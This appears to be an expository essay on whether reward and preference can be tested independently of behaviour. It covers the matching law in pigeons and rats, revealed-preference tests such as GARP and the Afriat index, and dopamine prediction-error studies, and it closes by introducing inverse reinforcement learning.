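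Matching failed when Herrnstein removed the delay after switching. Two pigeons that got about 66 per cent of their food from the left key made only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks there. He argued that without the delay, the first peck after a switch sometimes produced food, which rewarded switching and evened out the pecks. The birds switched much more often without the delay, which was separate evidence for this explanation. But he suspected that a delay longer than 1.5 seconds might make pigeons favour the richer key by more than its share of the food. If so, exact matching depends partly on the delay the experimenter chooses.

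Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, allowed for such failures with a more flexible equation. With b for the constant he called k, it is

B₁/B₂ = b · (R₁/R₂)ᵃ

The exponent a is the animal's *sensitivity* to differences in reward, and b is its *bias* towards one option for other reasons, such as a key that is easier to peck. When both are 1, this is Herrnstein's law. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 for animals. With this sensitivity and no bias, an animal that gets twice as much food from one option will choose it about 1.74 times as often as the other, rather than twice. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports matching in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people, but says that in most studies the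 animals choose the better option less often than the original law predicts.

Baum's equation is harder to refute than Herrnstein's law because the researcher estimates a and b from the animal's own choices. With two different pairs of schedules, some values of a and b will fit almost any result, just as we can draw a straight line through any two points. A third pair can contradict the equation, because the logarithms of the ratios then have to fall on one line. In the animal experiments they usually come close, and the equation accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variation, so it describes a real regularity.

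### Rachlin's tautology

In these equations, R is the number of rewards. Psychologists also wanted to compare rewards that differ in size, delay or kind, so they replaced the number with *value*. Under the revised law, animals divide their time between options in proportion to the value of what they get from each.

Rachlin (1971), in *On the tautology of the matching law*, argued that no experiment can test this version. He derived it from the assumption that nothing constrains an animal's choice except the schedules. On that assumption, if an animal spends 70 per cent of its time on the left, what it gets there must be worth more to it. Even if both sides give the same grain equally often, a psychologist can say that the left side is worth 7/3 times as much, perhaps because it is warmer or the key is easier to peck. If her only evidence for this is the pigeon's preference, she could have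 explained any other division just as well. Rachlin still valued the law as a simple statement of the assumptions behind experiments on choice.

Peter Killeen replied in 1972 that psychologists can use the law either as a generalisation about measured rewards, which can be false, or as part of a system of equations that defines value, in which case it is a tautology within that system. When animals fail to match, he thought, the usual reason is that the experimenter has measured the rewards on the wrong scale. For example, four seconds of access to grain may not be worth twice as much as two seconds. But if the scale is right and the animals still don't match, psychologists have to revise the law or accept that it doesn't cover that kind of experiment. Killeen added that matching is only one possible definition of value, and that psychologists might replace it with a more useful one.

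Reading value off choices seems to rule something out when the experimenter can check the scale of values without looking at the result she wants to explain. One way is to use some choices to predict others. Suppose a pigeon can get different grains equally often from two keys. It pecks twice as much for wheat as for barley, and three times as much for barley as for hemp. If each grain has a single value, wheat is worth six times as much as hemp, and the pigeon should make about 86 per cent of its pecks for wheat when it chooses between wheat and hemp. If it makes 60 per cent, no set of three values fits all its choices. The claim that each grain has a constant value would then be false, though the definition of value would still be true by the meaning of its words.

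Another way is to measure value without offering a choice. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) proposed that an animal's preference for a situation and the persistence of its behaviour there when something disrupts it both measure the effects of past reinforcement. A psychologist could test a pigeon in red and green light separately, disrupt its pecking by feeding it before some sessions, and see in which light the pecking persists more. If pigeons regularly pecked more persistently in the light they avoid when given a choice, preference and persistence would not be measuring the same thing.

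### A ceiling that should not have moved

Herrnstein extended the law in 1970 to animals with only one lever or key. He reasoned that a rat with one lever still has a choice, because it can groom, explore or rest instead, and these activities have rewards of their own. If the rat's total behaviour is a constant amount k, and it matches, then

B = kR/(R + Rₑ)

where B is the rate of pressing, R is the rate of reward for pressing, and Rₑ is the rate of reward from everything else. Take k to be 100 presses a minute and Rₑ to be 20 rewards an hour. With 20 rewards an hour from the lever, the rat should press 50 times a minute. With 60 rewards it should press 75 times, and with 180 it should press 90 times. As the rewards increase, the rate of pressing approaches k but never exceeds it.

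Researchers don't observe Rₑ, the rewards from everything else, but estimate it by fitting the curve to the rat's pressing. Rₑ might seem able to explain any result if the theory didn't also restrict k. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* explains that researchers often interpret k as the limit on how fast the animal can respond, which depends only on the response. Making the reward sweeter should therefore change Rₑ, because each reward is now worth more compared with grooming or resting, but not k.

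Heyman and Monaghan (1994), in *Reinforcer magnitude (sucrose concentration) and the matching law theory of response strength*, examined this with seven rats that worked for sugar water. Dallery, McDowell and Lancaster (2000), in *Falsification of matching theory's account of single-alternative responding*, then tested a wider range of concentrations. Their eight rats pressed levers on the same eight schedules at each concentration, so the researchers could fit a curve for each one and compare the values of k. The value of k stayed roughly constant over concentrations like those in the earlier study but changed when the researchers added weaker solutions. Experiments that varied the rats' thirst instead of the sweetness had a similar outcome.

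The experiment refuted the theory only because the theory required k to be the same at every concentration, and it wasn't. Herrnstein's curve fitted the rats' pressing well at each concentration, so the experiment would have counted as a success if judged by fit alone.

McDowell (1986), in *On the falsifiability of matching theory*, had already pointed out that matching theory can avoid such a refutation if it is written as pure algebra, with no requirement that k stay constant. This keeps the equations but gives up one of their predictions. In *On the Classic and Modern Theories of Matching* (McDowell, 2005), he judged the classic theory "almost certainly false" but considered a modern version, built on Baum's equation, still tenable. This is a better defense, because the modern theory predicts when and how researchers will see k change if they fit the classic equation, and those predictions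 could have been wrong.

After McDowell reviewed the evidence in *On the theoretical and empirical status of the matching law* (2013), a critic, Caron, called several of his analyses unreliable. McDowell replied in *Understanding matching theory and its application to data* (2013) that the criticisms rested on mistakes. In 2017 he and three colleagues reported a further experiment that they took to falsify matching theory and support an evolutionary theory of behaviour. Whoever is right, versions of matching theory with fixed constants have proved fairly easy to refute.

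### Matching and maximising

Economists usually assume that people choose the best option available, but an animal that matches doesn't always do this. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory*, described matching as a state in which every option the animal still uses gives the same average return. Suppose that option A gives 6 − 4s units of food and option B gives 5 − 4s, where s is the share of recent choices that went to A. At any value of s, A gives one unit more than B, so an animal that compares average returns will choose A more and more often, until it chooses A every time and gets 2 units per choice. If it had always chosen B, it would have got 5.

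An experiment with options like these could show whether animals match or maximise their food, but on many ordinary schedules the two theories make nearly the same predictions. In 1983 Rachlin argued that new data supported maximising, and Kagel, Battalio and Green separately argued the same. Prelec (1983) replied in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory* that the data favoured neither theory.

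A defender of maximising can also change what the animal is supposed to maximise. *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* describes a case where this always works. Let u₁ and u₂ be the shares of behaviour that go to two options, and r₁ and r₂ the returns from them. The shares that maximise

r₁ ln u₁ + r₂ ln u₂

are u₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and u₂ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is the matching law. So an animal that matches always maximises something.

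But the returns are part of this formula, so what the animal wants changes whenever the experimenter changes the schedule. Economists normally assume that a shopper's tastes stay the same while prices and her income change. If they could assume new tastes for each purchase, they could explain any purchase as the best one available.

### Purchases that no stable preference can explain

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases alone, without utility, which nobody could measure. He assumed that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she will not buy the other bundle when she could afford the first. A shopper's receipts could show that this assumption is false.

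Suppose that she buys apples and pears in two different weeks and spends 10 each time:

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples 1, pears 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Week 2: apples 2, pears 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

In week 1 the shopper bought the bundle with more pears, although she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and had 2 left to spend on more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the bundle she bought. In week 2 she bought the 4 apples and 2 pears, although the bundle with more pears would have left her 2 to spend. No fixed preference that favors more fruit over less can explain both purchases.

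Samuelson's condition compares only two bundles at a time. A shopper could contradict herself in a longer cycle by choosing A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when she could afford A. (Raters who compare AI systems' responses can produce cycles too.) Economists therefore use a stronger condition, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. GARP forbids any cycle of bundles, each revealed preferred to the next, in which at least one rejected bundle cost strictly less than the one bought instead.

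The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, in slightly different terms, that GARP captures everything the theory of a stable preference implies about a finite list of purchases. If the list satisfies GARP, there is a continuous utility function that increases with every good, has the usual diminishing returns, and makes each purchase the best the budget allows. If the list violates GARP, no increasing utility function fits it. Without the requirement that utility increase, any list would fit, because someone who doesn't care what she gets could buy anything.

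Afriat's proof turns the question into a set of inequalities. For each purchase t, we look for a utility number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which represents what an extra unit of money is worth to the buyer. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ · (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices)

In the fruit example, each difference in cost is 8 − 10 = −2. We therefore need U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

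The theorem also shows that some assumptions about utility can't be tested with data of this kind. If any increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets, then one with diminishing returns fits it too, so the list can't rule out diminishing returns.

But once the economist has seen week 1, she can use the theory to predict that if the shopper spends 10 again in week 2, the shopper will buy more than 3⅓ pears. Any bundle on the new budget with fewer pears was affordable in week 1, when the shopper rejected it, and the week-1 bundle would cost less than 10 in week 2. The theory doesn't predict which of the remaining bundles she will choose. The claim that she will buy what she prefers predicts nothing by itself. Adding the assumption that her preferences haven't changed since week 1 rules out a third of what she can buy.

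### How hard the test is

Now suppose that apples and pears cost 1 each in both weeks, and that the shopper spends 10 in week 1 and 20 in week 2. On a graph of apples against pears, her two budget lines don't cross. In week 2 she can afford anything she could have bought in week 1, so whatever she buys is revealed preferred to her earlier purchase. In week 1 she couldn't afford what she buys in week 2. She can't contradict herself whatever she buys, so her purchases can't count against the theory.

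The same can happen when relative prices change, if income rises enough. This was a problem for economists who tested the theory on national statistics. Hal Varian found in 1982 that postwar American consumption satisfied GARP. But consumers grew richer almost every year, so the budgets seldom crossed and the data had little chance of violating it.

Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that economists measure a test's power by calculating how often someone who chose at random would fail it. In the fruit example, the two budget lines cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ pears. To violate GARP, a shopper must choose a week-1 bundle that is also affordable in week 2, and a week-2 bundle that is also affordable in week 1. Such bundles make up a third of each line. If every point on each line is equally likely, a random shopper violates GARP with probability ⅓ × ⅓, or about 11 per cent. For the parallel budgets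 the probability is zero. Passing the fruit test is therefore only slightly better evidence of a stable preference than passing the parallel-budget test, which nobody can fail.

Economists also need to measure how bad a violation is, since a person who contradicts herself over a penny may still be choosing almost as the theory predicts. Afriat's *efficiency index* does this by counting a bundle as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e for which no violation remains, so a person who never violates GARP scores 1. In the fruit example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10 each time, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, this means the shopper's choices are consistent if we allow her to waste up to a fifth of her money.

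However, a high index is impressive only if random choices would score much lower. On the two fruit budgets, even the most inconsistent choices would score 0.5, and most random choices would score 1.

In 2011 Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford combined a theory's success with the difficulty of the test, using a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1991. The measure is the share of actual observations that agree with the theory minus the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything agrees with every observation but scores 1 − 1 = 0. In the fruit example GARP allows about 89 per cent of the possible pairs of purchases. This makes the test easy to pass, so a shopper who passes scores only about 0.11, while one who fails scores about −0.89.

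Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish households that recorded what they bought over several quarters. Nearly all the households passed GARP, but random purchases on the same budgets would nearly always have passed too, so the theory's score was close to zero. The purchases therefore provided little evidence about whether the households had stable preferences.

An experimenter can do better by choosing budgets that cross. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman reported such an experiment in 2014, with 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each participant made 25 choices, each time picking a point on a budget line to divide tokens between two accounts. They knew that the experimenters were equally likely to pay out either account. The lines varied at random and often crossed, so participants who chose at random would very likely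 have contradicted themselves.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove all the violations. Most people were therefore fairly consistent, but the strict version of the theory, which allows no violations, was false for many of them. Participants with more education or income were more consistent on average than those with less, and younger participants were more consistent than older ones.

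Choi and his colleagues also compared the scores with people's household wealth outside the experiment. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and families. This suggests that the index measures something about how people make decisions, since the scores could easily have been unrelated to wealth. It doesn't show that consistency makes people rich.

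GARP does not require a preference to be sensible. A participant who put everything in the left account all 25 times would score a perfect 1, because her choices fit a preference for having more in the left account. Yet the accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever tokens in the right account were cheaper, she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by choosing the right account. Choi and his colleagues therefore also looked for such choices. To count them as mistakes, they had to assume that people want more money, an assumption GARP does not include.

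### What consistent choices reveal

Amartya Sen's 1973 objection to equating choice with preference applies even to perfectly consistent choices. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must decide separately whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each wants only the shortest possible sentence for himself, but both follow a moral rule against betraying a partner, so neither confesses. An economist who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's sentence.

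The economist would mistake the prisoners' aims, and so would be wrong about why they are better off. People may also choose out of habit or duty, or because everybody else makes the same choice, and these choices can be as consistent as those of someone who carefully pursues her own good.

Sen also asked why anyone would expect choices to be consistent. If a purchase were only a movement of the hand towards the pears, there would be no reason to expect the next one to agree with it. He thought economists found Samuelson's condition plausible because they already saw purchases as expressions of preference, not because they had tested it. There were few tests then, but there have since been many, so economists can now defend the condition with evidence. Sen was still right that it didn't begin as a discovery about behaviour.

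He later argued, in a 1993 paper, that we can't even tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's motives. A polite guest declines the last apple, but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices are inconsistent if her options are just "an apple" and "no apple", because adding a second apple reverses her choice between them. They are consistent if "taking the last apple" counts as a different option, because she didn't have that option when there were two.

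An economist can remove every violation by redescribing the options whenever choices seem to conflict, just as a psychologist can by finding extra value on the pigeon's left key. The two fruit purchases become consistent if "pears in week 1" and "pears in week 2" are different goods, or if the shopper's tastes changed over the weekend. Such explanations are sometimes true, and we could check the one about the guest by seeing whether she takes the last apple when she eats alone. The theory is testable only if economists decide which goods count as the same before they look at the choices, or find other evidence of a change.

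Many economists reply that they don't need to know what people want or why. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge economic theories by their predictions and not by whether their assumptions are realistic. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a stricter version in 2008. On their view, "she prefers pears" means only that she would choose them, and evidence about her feelings or brain can't refute a model of her choices.

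This reply works if an economist wants to predict how many pears people will buy after a tax on apples. She can estimate their preferences from last year's purchases, and her prediction for next year can turn out to be wrong. But the reply doesn't justify the claim that the tax harms people by keeping them from buying what they prefer. For that she needs evidence that people benefit from what they choose, and smokers who buy cigarettes every week may not.

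Even prediction sometimes depends on the motive. A prisoner who keeps quiet out of loyalty may confess if his partner is a stranger, and one who keeps quiet because he fears revenge may confess once his partner is locked away for life. Their past choices could be identical, so an economist who knew only those choices could not predict which of them would confess in either situation.

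## Can the brain supply an independent measure of reward?

An economist who can't tell loyalty from fear in a prisoner's behavior might hope to find the difference in his brain. The psychologist with the rat could hope for something simpler. If some brain signal marked pellets as rewarding before the rat had learned anything, she could record it, predict that pellets would strengthen lever pressing, and then test the prediction.

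Researchers can't find a reward signal in the brain by following the nerves inward from the sense organs. The eye has receptors for light, but the body has no receptors specific to reward. Schultz (2015) says such receptors would have given reward a physical definition. Researchers therefore have to start from behaviour.

### Electrodes that rats switch on

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current while it wandered an open area. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. He and his colleagues then tested the effect in a box like Skinner's. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would press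 a lever to stimulate themselves.

Olds had seen a rat go back for more electrical stimulation of its brain before any rat had a lever to press. This behavior is close to Thorndike's test for a satisfier. The prediction that stimulation would also strengthen lever pressing could have failed, and it does fail at many sites in the brain. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves at 36 sites and avoided stimulation at 11, while stimulation at the other 29 had no motivational effect.

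Researchers classed a brain site as rewarding by what rats did to stimulate it, so stimulation didn't give them a measure of reward independent of behaviour. Knowing that current in the septal area reinforces lever pressing also doesn't tell us whether a food pellet will. To find that out from the brain, researchers would have to record from it instead of stimulating it, and find activity that pellets produce and neutral clicks don't.

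### A signal that depends on surprise

The best candidate is dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to send signals. Early experiments suggested that it converts every experience to a common scale of reward. Caplin and Dean describe in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008) how recordings from monkeys refuted this idea.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in a thirsty monkey while it learned that a tone came shortly before fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived and ignored the tone. Once the monkey had learned the connection, they fired at the tone and no longer responded to the juice. If the tone sounded and no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual level when the juice was due. The juice hadn't changed, so the neurons weren't simply registering how good it was.

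Most neuroscientists concluded that dopamine signals a *reward prediction error*, the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. In models of learning, the error at each moment is

error = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward at that moment, and V is how much reward the animal expects to come, just before and just after it. Let the juice be worth 1. A trained monkey expects nothing before the tone and 1 after it, so the error at the tone is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These are the burst, the silence and the dip that Schultz saw. The model then adds a fraction of each error to the expectation that came before it, so the errors also drive the learning.

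### Two unknowns in one signal

In this example, we assumed that the juice was worth 1. We can't read a reward value off the juice itself, and we can't observe what a monkey expects. The economists Caplin and Dean compared this with the problem Samuelson faced with utility. Someone who can choose values for both the rewards and the expectations after seeing the recordings may be able to make many different signals look like prediction errors.

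Neuroscientists usually deal with this by adding assumptions. They might assume that reward is proportional to the amount of juice or money, calculate expectations from a particular learning model, and test whether brain activity correlates with the prediction errors. If there is no correlation, the hypothesis may still be true and the learning model wrong, and even if there is one, other theories may fit just as well. Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment and plotted plain reward next to the prediction errors from two learning models. The three curves nearly coincided, so brain activity that correlated with one would have correlated with all three.

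A rival theory is that dopamine responds to *salience*, or how surprising or striking an event is. Caplin and Dean thought that a committed supporter of either theory could always find a definition of reward or salience to fit the data. In *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, Gershman (2017) acknowledged that dopamine neurons deviate from the prediction error hypothesis in several ways, and explained this by assuming that the animal has probabilistic beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. He may be right, but no recording will count against the hypothesis if theorists can revise the beliefs they attribute to the animal whenever the data don't fit.

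### Three conditions that any prediction error must meet

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, avoided these assumptions by working out what must be true of dopamine for it to be a prediction error under some set of rewards and expectations. Economists use GARP in the same way, to test whether any stable preference could explain a list of purchases.

Suppose that a person holds a lottery ticket that will either win or lose her $5, and we measure the dopamine released when she learns the result. Write δ(z, p) for the amount released when she gets prize z from lottery p. The hypothesis is that we can assign a reward to each prize and an expected reward to each lottery so that δ depends only on these two numbers, rises with the first and falls with the second. A certain prize must carry an expected reward equal to its actual reward, and δ must be the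 same whenever the two are equal. It follows that:

- If winning releases more dopamine than losing when the chance of winning is 25 per cent, it must also do so at 75 per cent. Otherwise winning would be both more and less rewarding than losing. (In symbols, if δ(z, p) > δ(w, p), then δ(z, q) > δ(w, q).)
- If a win releases more dopamine at 25 per cent than at 75, a loss must too. Otherwise the first lottery would have both a lower and a higher expected reward than the second. (If δ(z, p) > δ(z, q), then δ(w, p) > δ(w, q).)
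- A certain win and a certain loss must release the same amount, because neither is a surprise.

The table shows what three theories predict if winning has a reward of 1, losing has a reward of 0, and the expected reward is the probability of winning. The salience values are one minus the probability of the result.

| Chance of winning | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, win | – | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
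| Prediction error, loss | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | – |
| Salience, win | – | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Salience, loss | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | – |
| Plain reward, win | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain reward, loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

On a graph of a prediction error, the lines for wins and losses never cross, slope the same way, and have matching end points. The lines for salience cross at 50 per cent and slope in opposite directions. The lines for plain reward are flat and don't cross, but their end points are at different heights. No choice of rewards and expectations could turn salience or plain reward into a prediction error.

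Caplin and Dean also proved the converse for two prizes. If the dopamine measurements meet all three conditions, some set of rewards and expectations will fit them. With more than two prizes, further conditions are necessary.

The conditions are still fairly weak. A signal that never changed would satisfy them, because we could assign every prize and lottery the same reward. The first two rows of the table would also satisfy them with their signs reversed, if we said that losing $5 is more rewarding than winning $5. Experimenters therefore have to check separately that the signal varies and that it is higher for wins.

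They also have to assume that expectations stay the same throughout the experiment. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, pointed out that a model in which expectations change from trial to trial could explain any result in data of this kind. To test such a model, experimenters would need to record which prizes each lottery had paid before. A better earlier prize should then lower the response to the next prize, and the effect should be smaller the longer ago the earlier prize came.

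### What the scanner found

Caplin and Dean ran the experiment with two neuroscientists, Robb Rutledge and Paul Glimcher. They scanned 14 people but excluded two who moved too much. On each trial, a participant chose a lottery and then found out whether they had won or lost $5. The scanner measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region that receives a lot of dopamine. It did so indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen.

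Over nearly 3,000 trials, activity in the accumbens met all three conditions. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, reported that the striatum (the larger structure that contains the accumbens), the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex also met them, but the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded in behind the temples, did not. Studies that rely on a particular learning model have reported prediction errors in or near the insula, so the stricter method can rule out a proposed prediction error signal that correlations support.

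The successes are weaker evidence. The researchers measured blood oxygen, not dopamine, and pooled the data as if they came from one person. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) notes that the accumbens result might combine two signals that differ in timing and size. The test also establishes only an order of rewards, as *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (Caplin and Dean) acknowledges, so it doesn't show how much better one prize is than another. With only two prizes, winning $5 and losing $5, the order was already known.

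Caplin also asked whether the numbers we recover from the brain are "rewards" in the usual sense, and whether they agree with anything measured outside the scanner. If they didn't predict what people choose or learn, we would have a well-tested theory of the nucleus accumbens, but it wouldn't help us test the law of effect.

### Comparing dopamine with choices

*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compares dopamine responses with an animal's choices. The researchers first used the choices to estimate how much different amounts of a drink were worth to the animal. They then compared two gambles with the same average amount, one giving 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres and the other 0.1 or 1.2, each with equal probability. When they fed the dopamine responses into a learning model, it learned a higher value for the riskier gamble, which matched the animal's choices.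 A signal that followed only the average amount would have produced equal values for the two gambles.

Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, changed what rats wanted by letting them fill up on either food or sugar water. The rats then chose between the two while the researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine fell for whichever one the rats had just filled up on. After they had filled up on food, it also rose for the sugar water. When the rats were hungry again, dopamine returned to its earlier pattern.

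These results still depend on behaviour, because the researchers used choices to check whether dopamine was measuring reward. But once a thermometer has agreed with other signs of heat often enough, we can use it where we have no other signs. A psychologist could likewise record a rat's dopamine response to an unexpected new food and use it to predict whether the food will reinforce lever pressing. Because the prediction could be wrong, this test would answer the charge of circularity.

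### Does dopamine cause the learning?

A signal could follow reward perfectly without contributing to learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine contributes by making rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so that they could switch the neurons on through an optical fibre. They used an effect called *blocking*, in which rats that already know that one cue predicts sugar water learn little about a second cue presented with it. According to the prediction error theory, they learn little because the sugar water no longer surprises them. When the researchers switched on the dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, apparently because the stimulation replaced the missing prediction error.

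This shows that dopamine can cause learning, but not what the rats learned. They might have attached value to the second cue, or learned that sugar water comes after it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments that tested which it was. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons, rats connected cues with whatever came next, even another cue with no value, but the cues did not become valuable.

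Dopamine recordings support the same conclusion. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was associated with food. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward. If that is right, a dopamine response to an event isn't enough to show that the event is rewarding. A psychologist would first have to rule out that the event was merely unexpected.

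### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in 1998 that dopamine has to do with how much an animal *wants* something, not how much it *likes* it. They judged liking from facial reactions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum stop looking for food and starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar as other rats do.

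"Reward" may refer to at least three things: what an animal enjoys, what it will work for, and what teaches it to repeat an action. These usually go together, so one word has been enough. But the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains in Olds and Milner's experiment may have wanted the stimulation without enjoying it. If we measure liking by facial expressions, evidence could show that the claim "animals learn to repeat what they like" is false.

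The theory of wanting makes risky predictions too. If dopamine makes a food cue attractive, animals with weaker dopamine signals should approach the cue less. *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* (2015) describes mice whose dopamine neurons lacked a receptor that probably helps the neurons fire in bursts. The mice had trouble learning which action earned a reward, but they approached the cue and the place where food arrived as much as normal mice did. This counts against the theory, though the researchers warned that the result could be interpreted in other ways. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) reported more favourable evidence in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*. In their rats, dopamine mattered for seeking a reward in response to a cue but not for collecting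 it.

### Looking back for causes

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than signaling prediction errors. On their account, an animal that comes across something important looks back to see what usually precedes it. They gave mice drops of sugar water at random times, without a cue. If dopamine signals prediction errors, its response to the drops should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting. Jeong and colleagues found that it grew.

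A defender of prediction errors could reply that the mice were still learning how good sugar water is. An experimenter could test this by letting mice drink plenty of it in their home cages before the experiment.

Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment on mice. An odour predicted a reward, and the mice sometimes got extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, both dopamine and licking responses to the odour declined. When a different odour came before the extra rewards, neither declined. Qian and colleagues argued that Jeong's model can't explain this difference, but that a prediction error model can if the mouse also learns what to expect between trials. That condition gives the theorist some freedom, but the team also trained neural networks to predict rewards, and the networks learned similar expectations without being designed to.

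Others object that the prediction error models predict little about behaviour. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) points out that these models predict the strength of an association but don't specify how that strength affects what an animal does. They can therefore predict that one group will respond more than another, but not how much more. Some behaviour analysts have the same complaint about response strength.

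### Repeating an action that brings no reward

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that strengthens behaviour but doesn't seem to involve reward. Their mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for water, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. The researchers recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to the outcome, and didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

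Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this signal is an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in their movements. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the mice made the same movement.

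The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mice made one of the choices. Over a session, the mice came to favour that choice. But when they received the stimulation just for being in a particular place, they neither sought nor avoided that place. So the stimulation was a reinforcer by Skinner's definition, at least in the task with the sounds, but not a satisfier by Thorndike's. Stimulation in the front of the striatum instead attracted mice to a port when they could choose freely, but didn't bias their choices in the task with the sounds. Neither kind of stimulation strengthened every response, which is a further problem for Meehl's Weak Law.

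The new signal, the action prediction error, is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a connection. It can't explain learning on its own. In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because it repeated whatever it had done before. A learner that also had reward prediction errors mastered the task faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. The function of the tail of the striatum is not settled, however, because dopamine there also responds to threats.

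### Experiments that could decide

Some of these theories could be true together, of different parts of the striatum or of different neurons. Where they conflict, the most useful experiments are those in which they predict opposite changes:

- If dopamine in a region signals errors about value alone, replacing one neutral cue with another equally neutral one should have no effect there. Costa and colleagues' results already count against this for the accumbens.
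- If dopamine makes things wanted, the response to a cue for salt should increase as soon as a rat becomes short of salt. If the rat has to learn the cue's value from prediction errors, the response should increase only after it has tasted the salt again.
- If an action prediction error trains habits, blocking it should leave mice able to learn from reward, but less likely to persist in an old choice once the reward has lost its value.

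A defender of reward prediction errors could explain an immediate response to the salt cue by saying that the rat worked out the new value of salt without tasting it. The result would then count only against the simpler model, unless defenders had said beforehand what the rat could work out.

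## Can every behaviour be explained by some reward function?

Psychologists who can't record from a brain have only behaviour to go on, and so do engineers who want a machine to learn what people want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. These methods start with the policy, assume that the agent pursues its reward well, and look for a reward function that would make the policy a good one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse. Engineers have used the methods for self-driving vehicles, because even a cooperative driver may struggle to describe what she is trying to achieve.

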